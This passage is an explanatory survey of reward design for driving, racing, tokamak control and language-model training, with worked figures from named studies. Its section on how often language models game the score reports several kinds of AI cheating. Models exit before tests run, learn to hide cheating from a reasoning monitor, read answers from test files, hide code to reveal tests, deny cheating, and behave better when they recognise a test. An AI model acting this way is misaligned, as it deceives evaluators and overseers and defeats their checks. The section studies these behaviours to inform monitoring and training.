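Where the correlation is low, the people or the benchmark may be wrong, and the study found examples of both. In one task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. A policy from one of the searches scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. A person or a model would have difficulty judging that force from the video.

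The benchmark's reward was flawed in two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the benchmark does not favour walking, whichever method is used to maximise its reward.

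There were only two raters, and they agreed much less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on the humanoid tasks were zero, so better-chosen raters would probably not have changed the conclusion.

More elaborate searches may not help much. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices, many from published methods, and only four clearly improved the scores. One was to keep the version of each policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last version. Additional rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

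Giving the judging model better information may help more. At one stage of the study, a vision-language model was scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only by watching the clips. They recommend supplementing the video with relevant measurements, such as the robot's speed if the task is about speed. A model that rates the comfort of a self-driving car would need accelerometer readings, because a hard stop can look smooth on video.

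## Rewards used in driving, racing and fusion control

Engineers wrote by hand the rewards used to train some of the strongest learned controllers for simulated cars, racing games and fusion machines. Some terms in these rewards measure an outcome people want, and others only guide learning.

### CaRL: progress along the route, reduced by infractions

Toromanoff and colleagues' 2020 reward, one of the seven that scored a crash higher than staying parked, became the model for later work in the CARLA simulator. Such rewards compare the car's speed, position and direction with the values a rule-based planner would choose, and add up the results. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a popular planner that uses this type of reward, and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the correct speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full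 reward for speed without risking a collision. CARLA's lights are red most of the time, so a car that waits through the short green phase soon earns this reward again.

Their own planner, also called CaRL, earns

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

at each step. RC is the percentage of the route the car covered in that step, each p is a factor between 0 and 1, and T is a penalty that applies only when the run ends.

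| Event | Effect on the reward | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along the route | Adds RC | Outcome |
| Collision or running a red light | Ends the run, T = 1 | Outcome |
| Leaving the road, running a stop sign or straying 30 m from the route | Ends the run, T = 0 | Outcome |
| Standing still for 90 seconds | Ends the run, T = 0 | Guidance |
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | p = 0 | Outcome |
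| Speeding | p falls to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit | Outcome |
| Distance from the lane centre | p falls to 0 at the lane marking | Guidance |
| Collision predicted within a second | p = 0.5 for the next 50 seconds | Mostly guidance |
| Exceeding up to six comfort limits | p falls as low as 0.5 for the next 50 seconds | Outcome |

Jaeger and colleagues say that the reward specifies what to do, not how to do it, but the lane-centre factor is an exception. They added it because the car otherwise learned to drive without regard to lanes.

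Multiplying the factors instead of adding them removes an incentive to stay parked. A parked car can score full marks for comfort and position, which would add to a sum, but the product is zero because RC is zero.

### Simple and complex rewards at different batch sizes

CaRL's reward gives an untrained policy less guidance than Roach's. Whether this hurt learning depended on the mini-batch size, the number of simulated steps used for each update. The table gives the average driving score out of 100, which is CARLA's measure of route completion reduced for infractions.

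| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, the car trained on the Roach reward stood still on many routes and collected rewards for its position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches reduce the randomness that would otherwise help a learner get out of such behaviour.

Large batches also let many simulators run in parallel. With a batch of 16,384, Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL on 300 million steps in a week on one eight-GPU machine. It scored 64, compared with 31 for a version trained on 10 million steps. Roach with its original settings scored 22, and a planner that imitated a rule-based driver scored 62. The rule-based driver scored 73, but it used information about upcoming hazards that no real car would have. Jaeger and colleagues did not train the Roach reward on 300 million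 steps, so the comparison between rewards relies on the smaller runs.

### CaRL's reward and the ordering test

CaRL's reward fails the test that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier driving rewards, because it ranks a crash halfway along the route above staying parked. Without discounting or soft penalties, a safe arrival returns 100, a crash halfway returns 50 − 1 = 49, and a car that stays parked returns 0. On a 1 km training route, the penalty for a collision equals the reward for driving 10 metres. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that it would not discourage an agent early in training from setting off. Their reward closely follows the driving score, which also ranks the crash above staying parked.

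The reward has no term for time either. Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor to make the car hurry, which puts a high price on delay. They use γ = 0.99 with ten steps a second, so waiting one second multiplies the value of everything that follows by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Suppose a car on a 1 km route travels at CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h. It earns about 0.046 points per step, and its discounted future reward is about 0.046/0.01 = 4.6 points. If it can go now with a probability p of crashing, or wait a second and go safely, going now is better when

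(1 − p) × 4.6 − p > 0.904 × 4.6,

which means whenever p is below about 8 per cent. Without the discount, the car would gain nothing by taking the risk.

A change made for a second simulator, nuPlan, happened to correct the ordering. nuPlan runs 15-second scenes based on recorded traffic, and a car that finishes its route early earns no more progress reward. In training, cars drove aggressively and did too little to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues therefore multiplied the original reward by 0.4 and added a bonus of 60 points for staying in the run, spread evenly over the scene. A safe trip now returns 100, a parked car 60 and a crash halfway about 50. The reward still leaves room for risk, since driving returns more than parking as long as the car completes more than about 21 per cent of its trips.

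After 500 million steps, CaRL scored 91.3 on nuPlan when the other cars replayed recordings and 90.6 when they reacted to the car it was driving. A second version replaced the multiplied penalties for comfort, speed and predicted collisions with a sum, weighted in the same proportions as the benchmark's score. After a billion steps, this version scored 93.9 and 93.1, and its comfort score in replayed traffic rose from 89 to 97. The same kind of sum did worse in CARLA, where a car could collect comfort and speed points by standing still. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it can't avoid driving.

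### GigaFlow: random weights and 1.6 billion kilometres

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GigaFlow, Apple's simulator for training driving policies. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of terms for reaching its goal, collisions, running red lights and stop signs, excessive acceleration and jerk, and staying centred and aligned in the lane. The two lane terms mainly guide learning, and the others measure outcomes or broken rules.

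As in some multi-objective methods, the policy receives the reward weights as an input. The program draws them at random for each agent, so the policy learns many driving styles at once. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. An agent cannot see the other agents' weights, so it has to learn to handle all of these styles. After training, lowering the weight on red lights makes the policy more likely to run them.

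A full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on eight GPUs. At the stated rate of less than $5 per million km, it costs under $8,000. Most of this driving is routine, and the policy learns little from it. The program therefore discards up to 80 per cent of the steps, dropping those where the action turned out about as well as expected. This makes training more informative without changing the reward.

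Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that a single GigaFlow policy beat the best specialised systems on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, without training on any of them. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan in reactive traffic, close to the tuned CaRL's 93.1. GigaFlow needed about a trillion steps, 1,000 times as many as CaRL, but its simulator is so much faster that Jaeger and colleagues consider the total compute similar. They suspect that GigaFlow needs more experience because it learns so many driving styles.

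### What later self-play systems found

The choice of reward still matters after extensive training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners for 100 billion agent steps on two rewards. The simple one covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, while the complex one added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. The researchers measured how often the planners caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves and among cars that followed a standard rule-based model. More training did not close the gap between the collision rates in the two kinds of traffic. The researchers consider GigaFlow's random reward weights a good way to close it, because these weights expose the policy to more varied drivers.

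In self-play, a group of identical drivers can also settle on conventions that work well among themselves but confuse people, because the reward doesn't penalise this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such conventions alien. They describe extensive reward engineering as a brittle, laborious way to prevent them, and add a small amount of human driving data instead. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model trained on human driving to reward the policy for behaving as people do.

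Other projects make the simulated traffic more varied. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that GigaFlow trained only on synthetic maps and gave all its agents the same kind of dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists different dynamics, goals and rewards.

### Gran Turismo: putting sportsmanship into numbers

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained GT Sophy to race in a realistic PlayStation game. GT Sophy's reward was a weighted sum of up to eight terms, and the designers tuned the weights by hand for each track.

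| Term | Amount before weighting | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the track, or zero when off course | Outcome |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent | Outcome |
| Off course | −(time off course) × speed², or × speed on the fastest track | Racing rule |
| Wall contact | −(time in contact) × speed² | Guidance |
| Tyre slip | A penalty that grows with the slip and its angle | Guidance |
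| Any collision | −1 | Courtesy |
| Hitting a car from behind | −(difference in velocity)² | Courtesy |
| Unsporting collision | −1, on the fastest track only | Courtesy |

Rewarding distance failed for the car on the roundabout, but it suits a race because the distance a car covers along the track in a fixed time measures its speed. Each training run lasted up to 150 seconds.

When rewarded only for progress, the agent did not learn to win, because it could follow a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a crash. Adding the passing term solved this. The term also reduces the reward when an opponent gains ground, so the agent cannot gain reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking.

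Sportsmanship was the hardest part to specify. Racing rules tolerate some contact, and human stewards judge blame from the context, but the game recorded only that two cars had touched. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line* describes the simplest response, which is to penalise the agent for every collision it is involved in. The designers also tried to assign blame, but as their rules became more precise, test drivers and stewards judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. The designers eventually penalised every collision regardless of fault and added extra penalties for those that were probably unacceptable. On the fastest track, raising the general collision penalty made the agent timid, so they added the narrower penalty for unsporting collisions.

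The agent's racing etiquette also depended on its training opponents. It became too aggressive when trained against only the game's built-in drivers and less competitive when trained against aggressive opponents, so Wurman and colleagues used a mixture.

GT Sophy's developers used tests and human review, rather than the reward, to choose the final agents. Training produced thousands of policies, which they filtered by lap times and collisions and then tested in set situations. A committee reviewed the results and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. For the chaotic start on the fastest track, the developers picked a separate policy and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres. In July 2021, GT Sophy lost its first team match against four top players by 86 points to 70. It won the rematch in October by 104 to 52, but in the last race it still received two penalties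 for excessive contact, while the human team received one.

### Fusion: how steeply to reward accuracy

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues trained a controller for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. It read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Some of the same researchers tried to make the controller more accurate in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023).

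Most of the reward's terms measure how far the plasma is from its target shape, position or electric current. Others discourage undesirable states, such as excessive coil currents. The program first converts each error into a score x between 0 and 1. Two settings control the conversion: an error at or below "good" scores 1, and an error equal to "bad" scores 0.1. The scores are then combined as

Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ).

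At α = 0 this is an ordinary weighted average. A negative α gives the worst scores more influence. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.60 at α = 0 but 0.33 at α = −5, so the controller can't make up for a badly placed plasma by getting the current exactly right.

Tracey and colleagues use "reward shaping" to mean changing the reward's "good" and "bad" settings, which adds no rewards for intermediate progress. For the plasma's shape, they narrowed the range by changing "good" from 5 mm to 0 and "bad" from 50 mm to 25 mm.

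| Error | Score, original settings | Score, narrower settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5 mm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 50 mm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 100 mm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

The original settings give no extra reward for reducing an error from 5 mm to 2 mm. The narrower settings do, but they give almost none for reducing it from 100 mm to 50 mm, which is the kind of improvement an agent needs to make early in training.

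The simulated results fit this pattern. When the controller only had to hold a plasma that started in the desired shape, the narrower reward cut the average shape error from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. A harder task was to form a "snowflake", in which two points where the magnetic field vanishes come close together. Controllers trained on the narrower reward from the start usually failed to form it, and their average error in placing these points was 1.20 cm, compared with 0.67 cm for the original reward.

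Training on the original reward first and then on the narrower one reduced the error to 0.29 cm. Tracey and colleagues report this as a 57 per cent improvement, but some of it came from the longer training. Equally long training on the original reward alone reduced the error to 0.54 cm, so changing the reward cut the error by about 47 per cent. Errors in the current and overall shape were slightly larger than with the original reward, though not significantly.

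Tightening the reward gradually worked less well than switching once. In the simple task, gradual tightening left the error at 0.49 cm, perhaps because the controller's estimates of future reward kept going out of date.

### The same controllers on the real tokamak

Tracey and colleagues then tested the controllers on the real machine. The table gives the shape error in centimetres for the simple holding task.

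| Controller | Simulation | Real tokamak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Updated training, original reward | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Updated training, narrower reward | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The narrower reward halved the error in simulation but increased it by about a quarter on the real tokamak. Each tokamak figure comes from a single experiment, so the difference could be chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the simulator's range, and that the more precise controller performed worse under those conditions.

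With the narrower reward, the error in placing the snowflake's two points fell from 3.66 cm in the 2022 experiment to 1.74 cm, a reduction of 52 per cent, although the paper's text gives 59.7. The plasma then became unstable, and the controller lost it 0.58 seconds after taking over. In simulation, the same controller's error was 0.27 cm.

To make a more flexible controller, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 120 plasma shapes from DIII-D, another tokamak, and hid 30 per cent of the magnetic sensors in each training run (*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*). In simulation, the policy's average error was 2.01 cm on a shape not used in training. It also followed changing shapes on the real machine, but they report no error figure for that test.

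### Does more simulation allow plainer rewards?

CaRL is the best evidence that a simple reward can outperform a more detailed one. Its reward performed worse than a more detailed one under the usual training settings, but better when each update used more experience. The simpler reward is not better aligned in every respect, since the CARLA version still scores crashing above staying parked. GigaFlow trained on far more experience and still used a reward with many terms.

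Designers of tokamak controllers have to work with slow simulation. Each simulated step covers a tenth of a millisecond and takes about two seconds on one processor core, so the simulator runs about 20,000 times slower than real time. GigaFlow, by contrast, runs 360,000 times faster than real time on its eight GPUs. Tracey and colleagues also saved time without changing the reward, by splitting a long experiment into three parts and letting some of the simulators start at the later ones. The controller reached a score of 96 out of 100 in about 10 hours instead of 40.

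More simulation also cannot make up for an attribute that the reward omits. The rewards for CaRL and GT Sophy have no fuel term, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list none for GigaFlow. CaRL penalises discomfort, but in CARLA the penalty starts only when braking exceeds 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can manage. In nuPlan, the limit is 4.05 m/s², a value based on human driving. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that the CARLA version might be uncomfortable in a real car, which the driving score would not reveal because it ignores comfort.

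### What the scores leave out about real roads

Driving benchmarks define good driving differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalise it at all. nuPlan can also give good driving a lower score. The recorded human drives score 93.5 when the other cars replay their own recordings, but only 80.3 when those cars react, because the recorded driver cannot respond to them. CaRL's score of 90.6 in reactive traffic therefore doesn't mean that it drives better than a person.

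GigaFlow averaged 3 million km between incidents in one test, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two figures are hard to compare because human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, distracted or in a hurry, while every road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, with reward weights that put safety first. The designers had also reduced the random disturbances.

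The Waymax result has a different weakness. Jaeger and colleagues object that the policy is given the lane the human driver used during the test, because the proper route data is not public. Their own tests are also limited, because they trained and tested CaRL in the same CARLA towns.

Both systems also get the positions of nearby road users from the simulator instead of working them out from camera images. GigaFlow adds some noise and hides some objects, but its designers say they largely left out perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since trained a driving policy through self-play directly from simulated images.

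*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes work towards deploying a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The policies built on GigaFlow's ideas and trained on a map of the city, but they scored below GigaFlow on CARLA and Waymax. The cars negotiated junctions without collisions in specially constructed scenarios, but they exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

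## Outcome, process and multiple rewards in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics, programming and conversation. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and a finished answer is a trajectory. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer, so it can be as sparse as a reward for reaching a destination.

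### Four ways to score an answer

| Reward | What earns it | What does the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | An answer that people would probably prefer | A neural network trained on people's comparisons |
| Outcome | A correct final answer, or code that passes its tests | A program |
| Process | Each sound step of the reasoning | People, or a network trained on their judgements |
| Rubric | Each item on a checklist that the answer satisfies | Usually another language model |

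Training with a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An outcome reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, but it works only if a program can check the result. A rubric can also score answers to questions that have no single right answer. For a question about chest pain, it might give 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance and 2 for asking about medication, and deduct 4 for suggesting an unsafe dose.

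The categories overlap. A coding reward can be the share of tests that a program passes, which gives partial credit for an outcome.

### Scoring answers against one another

GRPO, the algorithm mentioned earlier in connection with constraints, takes a group of answers to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward lies above or below the group's mean. *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), calls this number the answer's advantage. GRPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and limits how far one update can go. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a good step in a wrong answer becomes less likely along with the mistake that followed it.

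Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and one is correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the correct attempt has an advantage of 2.47 and the others have −0.35. If four attempts are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 0.94 and the wrong ones have −0.94. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

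For n attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of such an uninformative group is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |

An outcome reward is most informative for problems that the model solves about half the time. As the model improves, a problem that was too hard to be informative becomes informative and then becomes too easy, so developers have to keep supplying harder ones.

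Developers can also discard uniform groups and draw new prompts, a technique called dynamic sampling, which Liu and colleagues used in their mathematics experiments. The model still has to write the discarded answers. At a success rate of 1 per cent, it writes about 103 answers on average for each group of eight that it can use, compared with just over eight answers at a success rate of 50 per cent.

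### An accurate reward can still be slow to learn from

A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, but the scores can be so close that the model learns almost as little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this effect using two properties of a reward model:

- **Accuracy** is the share of pairs of answers that it puts in the same order as the true reward does.
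- **Reward variance** is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the mean reward, over the answers the language model currently tends to write.

Developers mostly compare reward models by accuracy, which measures alignment but ignores how far apart the scores are. The variance of the scores measures an aspect of informativeness.

Suppose a language model writes good, fair and poor answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish. Both reward models below use the full range from −1 to 1.

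| | Good | Fair | Poor | Gibberish | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1 | 0.00007 |
| Reward model B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −1 | 0.20 |

A ranks every pair correctly, while B scores the poor answer above the fair one. But nearly all of A's range is used to separate gibberish from everything else, which the language model can already do.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

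(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The result holds for both the true reward and the one used in training, and it does not depend on accuracy. In the example, B's variance is about 3,000 times A's, so the minimum time under A is about 14 times as long. Low variance slows training because training strengthens an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average. When all the likely answers score close to the average, each update is tiny, and Razin and colleagues show that the updates cannot grow quickly.

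The theorem gives only a minimum learning time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes learning arbitrarily slow, while another that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly makes it fast. Learning is fast with the inaccurate model because it gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the rest. The proof covers simplified models that store a separate number for every possible answer.

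To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its preferences, each with a different mix of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. A sixth reward kept the true ranking but shrank the differences between scores. The table shows four of these rewards and the true one, all on the same scale.

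| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The true score rose much more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model raised the true score faster than training on the true reward. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the true score levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking.

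After one pass, the correlation between variance and the gain in true score was 0.83. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's own answers and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a few rewards, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy correlates negatively here partly because they included the squeezed reward.

The other main experiment used four public reward models and several language models. The reward model that led to the highest true score differed between language models. The least accurate of the four on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every language model. Training on it raised its own score the most, without a matching rise in the true score.

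Most of these experiments used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation. This division would stretch A's scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 until they had the same effect as 0, 0.5 and 1. That should recover some of the lost speed, but it would stretch errors in the scores just as much. Razin and colleagues still report that their conclusions apply to GRPO.

When a developer uses a reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, and not for training, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

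### Rewarding the result, the steps or a checklist

Process rewards can help when correct answers are rare. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It gets the whole proof right in about 1.2 per cent of attempts (0.8²⁰). With an outcome reward, about 91 per cent of groups of eight attempts are uninformative because all eight score the same. If the reward is the share of correct steps instead, this happens in fewer than one in 10,000 groups.

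The early evidence for process rewards comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and used reward models to choose among them. A reward model trained on final answers chose a correct solution for 72.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 78.2 per cent for one trained on people's judgements of each step. The two reward models had different training data, and the experiment used them to select solutions, not to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

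In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) trained language models with both types of feedback. The two led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but with outcome feedback alone, more of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. In their best system, the share was 3.4 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent in the best earlier one. This difference would matter to a student who wants to follow the reasoning, though perhaps not to a developer who only needs the answer.

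A reward for steps can also fail in the same way as the metre reward for the car. If the score is the share of steps that are right, a solution with eight right steps out of ten scores 80 per cent. Adding ten trivially true steps raises the score to 90 per cent without improving the solution. The developer can instead score each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. This is potential-based shaping, and padding earns nothing because it doesn't change that chance. The developer has to estimate the chance, for instance by having the model finish the solution many times from the same point and counting how often the answer is right.

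Rubrics also give partial credit and can be used for work that no program can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used checklists to train a language model on medical questions. On a medical benchmark, it scored up to about 30 per cent higher than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. But the benchmark also marks answers with rubrics, which favours a model trained that way. A rubric neither rewards nor penalises anything its author left out, and the model can learn to write phrases that satisfy the judge.

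An outcome reward is less prone to such errors because a program compares the answer with a known one. The reward is close to the designer's goal for a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, but less so for software, because passing the tests is only evidence that the code works.

### How often language models game the score

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe reward hacking during the training of one of the company's models. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests. It found it could make the program exit before the tests ran, which the grader counted as a pass. A second language model that read the first model's written reasoning caught 95 per cent of such hacks, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

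They then penalised the model when the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning, which is a form of process reward. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it. The penalty depended on whether the reasoning looked honest, much like Byrnes's example of a penalty for getting caught lying.

Group-relative scoring can make such hacks spread quickly. If seven legitimate attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth exploits the grader, the exploit gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a real solution would get. Dynamic sampling also keeps the group, because its rewards now differ. When problems are harder relative to the model's ability, a larger share of the apparent successes are likely to be exploits.

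Several evaluators have measured how often finished models behave in this way. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts a Palisade Research experiment in which models had to beat a far stronger chess program. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports tests of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises, conducted for the company Dreadnode. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 tracker by the safety company Gray Swan, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts.

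| Source | Model | How often it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Ward | o3 | 88% of runs |
| Ward | o1-preview | 36% of 123 runs, counting failed attempts |
| Kouremetis | 22 models together | 37.1% of passes |
| Faisal | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% of scenarios |
| Faisal | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% of scenarios |
| peralice | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 30% of runs |
| peralice | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 10% of runs |

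The rates are not comparable with one another. For example, the chess game was practically impossible to win fairly, and o3 never did. The rates also describe behaviour after training, and a model may cheat in a test for reasons other than the rewards it received. None of them measures how often models cheat in ordinary use.

The amount of cheating found also depends on how thoroughly evaluators look for it. Kouremetis notes that two earlier audits of cybersecurity results found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs. In the new audit, models passed 41.5 per cent of the exercises but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files.

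Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Under the strictest instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after at least one of the warnings.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

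The low rates for the newest models suggest that developers have learned to prevent much of this. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But peralice found that adding one sentence to the prompt could change the rate. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. If newer models behave better when they recognise a test, low rates in tests are weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. peralice ran these experiments in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

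### Adding up several rewards

Developers often want an answer to be correct, short and properly formatted, so they give a reward for each and add the rewards together. Liu and colleagues show that GRPO can lose information when it rescales the total.

Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns 1 point, the totals are (0, 1). If the second earns both points instead, the totals are (0, 2).

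| Totals | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Advantages if each reward is rescaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.71 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1.41 | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1.41, 1.41) |

GRPO makes the same update in both cases, although the second group contains an answer that is better in every respect. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) calls this problem reward collapse.

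Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds them together. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that updates do not grow with the number of rewards. The constrained version of GRPO described earlier also divides each part by its own standard deviation.

GDPO does not recover every difference between answers that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO makes no update, and they write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. The advantages for each reward are non-zero, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), but with equal weights they add up to zero for every answer.

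In the first experiment, small language models learned to call external tools such as search functions. One reward checked the format, and the other scored the choice of tool and settings from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8 per cent accuracy and used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the model trained that way never learned the format.

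The second experiment gave one reward for answering a mathematics problem correctly and another for keeping the answer to at most 4,000 tokens. A short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one, and keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. Within about 100 updates, the model earned nearly all of the length reward, while its correctness fell.

Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. For GRPO, this may be partly because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. With a weight of 0.25, two such answers might have total rewards of 0 and 0.25, which GRPO turns into the same advantages as 0 and 1. The weight therefore has no effect on the problems where the model most needs longer reasoning.

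Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only for correct answers, which removes any reward for giving up early. This is like the combined attribute for a car that arrives without a collision. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Longer than 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
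| GRPO, any short answer rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, any short answer rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, only correct short answers rewarded | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, only correct short answers rewarded | 57.7% | 12.3% |

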